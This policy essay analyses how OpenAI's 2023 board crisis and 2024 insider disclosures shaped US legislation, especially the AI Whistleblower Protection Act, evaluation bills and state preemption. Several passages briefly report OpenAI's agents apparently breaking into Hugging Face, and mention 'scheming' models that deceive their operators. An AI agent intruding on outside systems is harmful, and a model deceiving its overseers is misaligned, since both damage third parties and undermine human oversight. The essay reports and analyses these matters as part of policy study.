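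The petition used the crisis better than lawmakers had, because it tied the dismissal to a legal test and didn't require the directors to have been right about Altman. But the petitioners weakened their argument by overstating the facts. They presented Altman's dishonesty about safety processes and his "toxic behavior" as established, based on a news report of Toner's account. They also wrote that "corporate insiders" had replaced the departing directors, which poorly describes Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

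OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever from the events of November 2023". They pointed to five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and the staff hotline. These changes were real, but little more than a year after the crisis, the board had proposed to give up its oversight of the business. The lawyers also said the petitioners were wrong to write that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. The petitioners had described the plan correctly when they wrote, and OpenAI changed it four weeks later.

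The two sides also disagreed about why the staff had backed Altman. The petitioners suspected a financial motive, which the lawyers called an "outrageous claim" with "zero support". Former employees then disputed the lawyers' version, citing financial incentives and distrust inside the company, according to a summary posted under *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* on the EA Forum. The motive hardly matters to the question of control, because employees who leave do as much damage to a board's position whether they act out of loyalty or to protect their shares.

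OpenAI did not argue that the crisis proved nonprofit control unworkable, even though it wanted a more conventional structure, perhaps because it was asking two attorneys general to believe that its charity was in good hands. One of its critics, the consumer group Public Citizen, made the argument instead. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* says that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit business "at least since November 2023". Public Citizen's *As OpenAI Goes For-Profit* sets out the group's demand that OpenAI pay for its transformation by funding a new charity with no ties to the company.

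Robert Weissman, one of the group's leaders, was also unhappy with the final deal. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". He overlooks the dismissal, which was at least an attempt to do so, and his case would be stronger if he had said that the directors tried once and failed.

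The signatories of the Not for Private Gain letter wanted to repair the nonprofit's control. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, they asked the attorneys general to make sure the board was informed, independent and willing to stand up to management, and to replace directors if it wasn't. The October 2025 deal is closer to this than to Public Citizen's proposal, although the attorneys general did not make OpenAI remove any directors.

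I find the case for repair more convincing. The 2023 directors acted hastily and gave the public no example of what Altman had done while the staff were choosing sides, so their defeat is weak evidence that no charity could control such a company. Public Citizen's new charity would have money and be safe from Altman's influence, but it would have no say over what OpenAI releases. Still, the group is right that legal control is worth little if the directors can't use it, and nobody has tested the new structure in a dispute with the chief executive.

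### What members of Congress wrote about instead

The only statement found from a member of Congress on the final deal is by Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), he said he was "thrilled" that a nonprofit "remains in control" and that his state was setting an example in corporate governance. He did not mention the nonprofit board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023.

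Elizabeth Warren had recounted Sam Altman's dismissal in an August 2024 letter with Lori Trahan, but her later letters about OpenAI concerned other things. On 17 January 2025, three weeks after OpenAI published its plan to end nonprofit control, she and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Altman about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. NBC New York reported that they suspected technology companies of trying to "cozy up" to the incoming administration to avoid regulation. Altman replied on X that the donation was personal and that nobody had sent him such a letter when he gave to Democrats.

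Three weeks after the attorneys general approved the restructuring, Warren asked the Trump administration whether it planned to support OpenAI with loan guarantees or tax credits, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). In January 2026 she told the company she feared it was "privatizing profits and socializing losses" (Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026)). Her worries are reasonable given how much OpenAI spends, but they concern the financial risk to taxpayers rather than the charity's power over the company.

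James Comer's May 2026 letter is the only congressional letter we found from after 2024 that recounts Altman's dismissal. Comer, the House Oversight Committee chairman, was investigating conflicts of interest, and he mentioned the crisis only to cite the former directors' complaint about Altman's investments. His main new example was Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million. Altman had reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at a price that would have raised the company's value more than sixfold. According to The Decoder, Taylor testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had stayed out of OpenAI's discussions about Helion.

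Comer said that his findings might lead to legislation on conflicts of interest and audits at nonprofits and startups. Such legislation would address part of what the old board complained about. He could have started from OpenAI's written promise to California, made six months earlier, to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. Comer asked for OpenAI's policies and for records of its audit committee, but he didn't mention the promise or ask whether OpenAI had kept it.

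## Which federal bills did the crisis advance?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act owes more to events at OpenAI than any other federal bill discussed here. The bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, responds to the 2024 disclosures and has not become law. None of these bills has a known link to Altman's dismissal. By autumn 2026, many sponsors of AI bills could cite a newer example, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

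### A framework older than the crisis

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their framework, an outline rather than a bill, in early September 2023, about ten weeks before the board dismissed Altman. CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Helen Toner worked, listed the framework's five parts: licensing by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harm, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

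Licensing was the most ambitious part of the framework. It would have required companies that developed sophisticated models, or models for high-risk uses, to register with the new body, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The body could have enforced the rules, and people harmed by AI could have sued. The framework also called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI from hostile countries.

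The framework predates the crisis, but the crisis could still have helped turn it into law. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal said he hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. The dismissal came six weeks before then, when OpenAI was widely discussed in Washington. No licensing bill by the two senators has been found from those weeks or from the months after the 2024 disclosures.

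On 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a more modest bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A developer that refused, or that released a model without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day.

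The department would test for dangers such as loss of human control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. Within 360 days it would recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Under the bill, a developer that takes part in the programme and supplies what the department requests may release its model, and no clause lets the department block a model that does badly in its tests. The bill would therefore make compulsory the kind of access that OpenAI gave the AI Safety Institute voluntarily in 2024. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) overstated the bill when it reported that developers could not release a model until it met the bill's safety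 criteria.

The bill's link to OpenAI is weak on the four checks. It came after both episodes, and its compulsory outside testing would partly address the complaint that GPT-4o's tests were rushed, although it sets no minimum time for a test. But its text mentions neither OpenAI nor corporate boards. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) presents the bill as a way to track risks to national security, civil liberties and workers. The senators had also wanted a federal body to oversee AI before either episode, which explains the bill at least as well as the episodes do.

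The bill went to the Commerce Committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders in mid-September 2026 for a vote on "their AI bill", presumably this one.

Two weeks later Hawley returned to the part of the framework he had always liked best, the right of injured people to sue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that he had announced a bill to make companies liable when they design AI agents recklessly. The bill would also let prosecutors charge companies that knew their agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. He did not say when he would introduce it.

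### Who wrote the whistleblower bill, and why

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Hawley. Five of the six senators had already dealt with OpenAI's insiders or their complaints. Grassley and Schatz had each written to Altman in the summer of 2024, and Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn had questioned witnesses at the hearing where Toner and William Saunders testified. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is a sponsor of the House companion bill, which LegiPlex lists as H.R. 3460.

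Grassley himself linked the bill to OpenAI. The press release from the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley cites his 2024 letter to Altman as background, which it describes as concerning OpenAI's "alleged use of illegally restrictive NDAs" and its severance and non-disparagement agreements. Coons was less cautious. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) omits the word "alleged" and says that AI companies' restrictive agreements "create a chilling effect" on staff who might go to the government.

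The bill therefore passes the first check for the 2024 disclosures, and it passes the third because it came a year after them. The fourth is harder to pass because Grassley had long campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements and might have written an AI bill anyway. The details of the bill are the best evidence that OpenAI's insiders influenced it.

### What the bill would protect

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. This avoids two gaps in SB 53, which protects only staff whose job involves managing serious risks and does not clearly cover former employees. The bill also applies to almost any employer, so a nurse could use it to report a hospital's dangerous diagnostic system. That breadth makes the bill more useful to workers but gives many businesses outside the AI industry a reason to oppose it.

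The bill protects reports about two kinds of problem. The first is a security lapse that could let someone steal technology at or near the state of the art. Saunders had told the Senate about this weakness at OpenAI eight months earlier. The second is an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill therefore protects reports about conduct that breaks no law, which OpenAI insiders had asked for in June 2024.

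*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law has used "substantial and specific" danger for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. Grassley knew that law well and could have borrowed the phrase without reading the open letter. But the bill also extends the standard to private AI companies and includes a clause about stolen models. Together, these provisions match the insiders' complaints closely enough to suggest that those complaints shaped the bill.

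The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees whose reports turn out to be wrong, as long as they "reasonably" believed they were reporting a vulnerability or violation. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes this test as good faith, but under the bill's wording an honest belief with no sensible basis would not be enough.

### An employee reports a rushed test

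Suppose an engineer has four weeks to test whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The first results worry her. Her managers cut the test to one week to meet a launch date. When she objects and writes to a member of Congress, the company fires her. No federal law sets a minimum length for such a test, so she has reported nothing illegal.

Existing securities law would probably not help her. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 mainly protects employees of publicly traded companies, and only when they report suspected fraud or breaches of securities rules. OpenAI was not publicly traded in 2024. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can apply at private companies, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that its ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. She would have had to report to the commission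 first, and to suspect a securities violation, for example that the company had falsely told investors its testing was thorough.

The bill would change the result, as long as she reasonably believed that the company was failing to respond to a specific danger.

| Whom she tells | Securities law, at a private company | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Generally no protection | Protected |
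| A member of Congress | Generally no protection | Protected |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission | Protected if she reasonably suspects a securities violation | Protected |
| A newspaper | No protection | No protection |

Without her worrying early results, she could say only that a week was too short to find out whether the model was dangerous, and the company would answer that she had identified no specific danger. This is a serious weakness, because the harm of a rushed test is that nobody learns what the danger is. The employees who complained about GPT-4o's schedule might have faced the same answer, since none of the public accounts describes a catastrophic capability that the tests missed.

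The timing of a disclosure could also cause problems, because the bill's text refers to a *failure to respond* to a danger. Sayidali and colleagues summarise it more broadly, as protecting people who disclose a danger. An engineer who raised the alarm before her managers had decided anything might be told that no failure had occurred yet. Congress could fix both problems by protecting reports of the danger itself and reports that a company has abandoned its own planned safety test.

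SB 53 might also protect this engineer, because assessing the danger is her job, but only if the danger met that law's threshold for a catastrophe, which the federal bill doesn't require.

### What she could win, and what a contract could still take away

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary reached no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury decide. An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. The bill would not give whistleblowers a share of any fine, unlike the SEC's programme, which pays those whose information leads to large penalties.

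The bill borrows its procedure and rules of proof from a law that protects airline workers. Under that law, an employee must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. These rules could decide cases where the two sides give different reasons for a firing. Sayidali and colleagues describe such a case at OpenAI, which fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies.

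The airline law also gives workers only 90 days to file a complaint. That deadline appears to apply under the bill, although the bill allows years for the later step of going to court. An engineer who spent four months looking for another job before calling a lawyer might miss the deadline.

The last clause responds most directly to OpenAI's exit agreement. No contract, policy or condition of employment could waive the rights in the bill, and an employer couldn't force a worker into private arbitration before she sought help from the Labor Department or a court. The ban on retaliation also covers "post-employment" terms. A company that cancelled a former employee's vested shares because she had gone to Congress would very probably break the law. It might also break the law by excluding her from a share sale for the same reason, the threat that Jason Kwon did not address in his reply to the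 Schatz group.

But the bill would protect only reports to the government and inside the company, not public criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to Sayidali and colleagues, because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. Under the bill, he could have signed and still reported a danger to the Attorney General, but he could not have safely told a newspaper. The bill would weaken the old exit agreement where it did the most harm, but a company could still use one to buy a former employee's public silence.

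### How far it got

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy in support, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no action after the referral, and no hearing on the bill has turned up. As chair of the Judiciary Committee, Grassley could hold hearings on AI but could not make Cassidy's committee vote on his bill.

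He tried to get around it in two ways. In June 2026, he and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members were still negotiating over that bill at the end of November, and no report has turned up showing that the amendment survived.

In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November, so the attempt evidently failed. It is not clear who objected or why.

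The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts first. Coons could reintroduce it under a Democratic majority, and bipartisan support for the earlier version should help.

### The bills of 2026

Several lawmakers who had questioned OpenAI in 2024 wrote or backed broader safety bills in 2026. Their involvement shows a continuing interest in the company, but it isn't evidence that the events of 2023 or 2024 led to the bills.

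Lori Trahan, who had recounted Altman's dismissal in her letter with Elizabeth Warren, joined Obernolte in June 2026 in releasing a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Sayidali and colleagues note that it also included whistleblower protections.

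In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk". Toner had suggested licensing auditors in 2024, but so had others. Trahan has made no known statement linking the bill to Altman's dismissal.

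Mark Warner and Schatz, who had both signed the July 2024 letter to Altman, introduced another bill with Andy Kim of New Jersey. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes the bill as part of a push that followed executives' warnings about rogue agents and growing anxiety among voters. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reports that a Republican senator blocked Warner's attempt to pass an AI safety bill, apparently this one.

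John Kennedy had asked Altman for concrete reforms in 2023 and Toner about liability in 2024. His own bill would require advanced models to have an emergency off switch, controlled by the company itself. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that fellow Republican Rand Paul objected when Kennedy sought unanimous consent on 16 September 2026. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build such a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

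| Proposal | Main sponsors | Date | Link to OpenAI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Blumenthal, Hawley | September 2023 | Predates both episodes | No single bill contains all of it |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Grassley, Coons | May 2025 | Grassley cites his 2024 letter to Altman | Not law; attempt at unanimous consent failed |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | September 2025 | None stated in the text | No action known beyond referral to committee |
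| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | July 2026 | Trahan co-signed a 2024 letter; no stated link to either episode | Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | July 2026 | No known link to either episode | Pending in the House when last reported |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | 2026 | No known link to either episode | Paul blocked fast passage |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner, Schatz, Kim | 2026 | Two sponsors signed a 2024 letter; newer warnings about agents explain it better | A Republican apparently blocked fast passage |

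Only the whistleblower bill does well on all four checks, and only for the 2024 disclosures. Some 2026 proposals explicitly respond to OpenAI's later conduct. For example, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced a bill on finding and controlling AI agents. The break-in gave sponsors a simpler case than the dismissal had, because the damage happened outside the company and OpenAI admitted that its agents were probably responsible.

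### Is there a bill about boards?

The dismissal raised questions about what a chief executive must tell directors, how independent those directors are, and whether a charity can control a company whose staff may leave. Neither the whistleblower bill nor the Risk Evaluation Act has a provision on any of these, and the published summaries of the other bills in the table do not describe one. A less prominent bill may have such a provision, but none of the bills that leading sponsors promoted in 2025 and 2026 is known to address the problem OpenAI's old board said it had.

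The whistleblower bill would probably not have helped Toner, because it covers employees and contractors and she was an outside director. It is also unclear whether the bill protects an employee who takes a concern to the board. Within the company, it covers reports to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" who can investigate or act. A court might have to decide whether that includes an unpaid director of the charity that controls the employer, who may be best placed to question the chief executive.

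Congress could go further by following the model of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required the audit committees of listed companies to consist of independent directors and to give staff an anonymous way to raise accounting concerns. The act also led to a ban on executives misleading the company's auditors. Similar safety rules for frontier developers could require managers to give directors complete test results and forbid them to mislead the directors about safety procedures. Such rules would address Toner's complaint without anyone having to decide whether the board was right to fire Altman.

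Sponsors had reasons not to regulate company boards. State law usually governs what directors owe a company, and rules about information would not have stopped OpenAI's staff from threatening to leave. Toner and Saunders, the insiders senators heard from, had asked for outside checks. Coons, the lead Democrat on the whistleblower bill, represents Delaware, whose laws govern OpenAI's board, and he was "thrilled" with what his state had negotiated.

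The closest federal measure is the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI and the other companies agreed to have independent auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Such a committee could give directors information that a chief executive would rather withhold, but no law requires a company to keep one.

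### Could Congress undo the state laws?

While Congress failed to pass its own whistleblower protections, some members tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Their proposals threatened SB 53's whistleblower section, the main legal result of the 2024 disclosures.

In the summer of 2025, Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into their budget package. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter version, a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on children's safety and the use of people's likenesses (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). Blackburn then abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against (Privacy Daily, *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*, 2025).

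SB 53 was still before California's legislature, and the moratorium might have kept it from taking effect. Hawley had also publicly opposed the moratorium, so two of the whistleblower bill's Republican sponsors helped defeat it. They had various reasons, and there is no sign that OpenAI's exit agreements were among them.

President Trump then asked Congress to put preemption into the defence bill, but Republicans left it out (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An order like this can lead to lawsuits and pressure states, but it does not repeal state laws. SB 53 took effect a few weeks later.

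The 2026 proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In October, OpenAI's rival Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have explicitly preempted SB 53. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if the model created a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that this could make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were. Anthropic replied that it would change the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds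 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Employees' protection depends heavily on which federal rules come with preemption. Grassley's bill has no preemption clause, so it would add to any state protection. If Congress displaced all of SB 53 and passed no whistleblower protection of its own, an engineer in California could lose the right to report a lawful but catastrophic danger, and her employer might no longer have to run an anonymous channel that reaches its directors. New York's protection would probably be safer, because it is part of a general labour law rather than an AI law.

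States have also passed more AI laws that Congress could override. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the California bills on independent safety assessments and AI auditors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Her version would threaten SB 53 much less, although "less strict" may be hard to apply to a state law that is stronger than the federal one on some points and weaker on others.

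### OpenAI asks for national rules

On 9 September 2026, the day Hawley opened his investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. It emailed congressional offices and urged members to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

This was partly a return to what Altman had told the Senate in 2023. It also fit OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, since Kwon had argued in 2024 that Congress rather than California should regulate the most powerful models. A national law can set a minimum for the whole country or replace stricter state laws, and the short passage IAPP quotes does not show which OpenAI wanted.

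The call made it much harder for opponents of regulation to argue that binding rules had no support among the companies that would have to follow them. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Trump was suspicious of the industry's support, and on 14 September he asked when business leaders had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

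Hawley was also suspicious, because he thought companies were using talk of the end of the world to avoid paying for ordinary damage. He objected to proposals from AI executives that would let their companies help write the rules and work together without breaking antitrust law, telling his subcommittee on 30 September, "No, no, no." He offered his liability bill as the alternative.

OpenAI's call moved the argument from whether to regulate to who would write the rules, whether state laws would survive and who would pay for harm, but it did not get a bill passed. The House had only one more week in session before the elections, and *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before then as "essentially shut". By 29 September, bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett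 and Gold, 2026).

OpenAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", and Blumenthal pointed out at Hawley's hearing that a company could decide to stop being morally bound, as Krishnan reported. The same day, according to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, and that executives had set the warnings aside to protect release dates. Employees had made much the same complaint about GPT-4o in 2024, when there was no federal law written to protect them.
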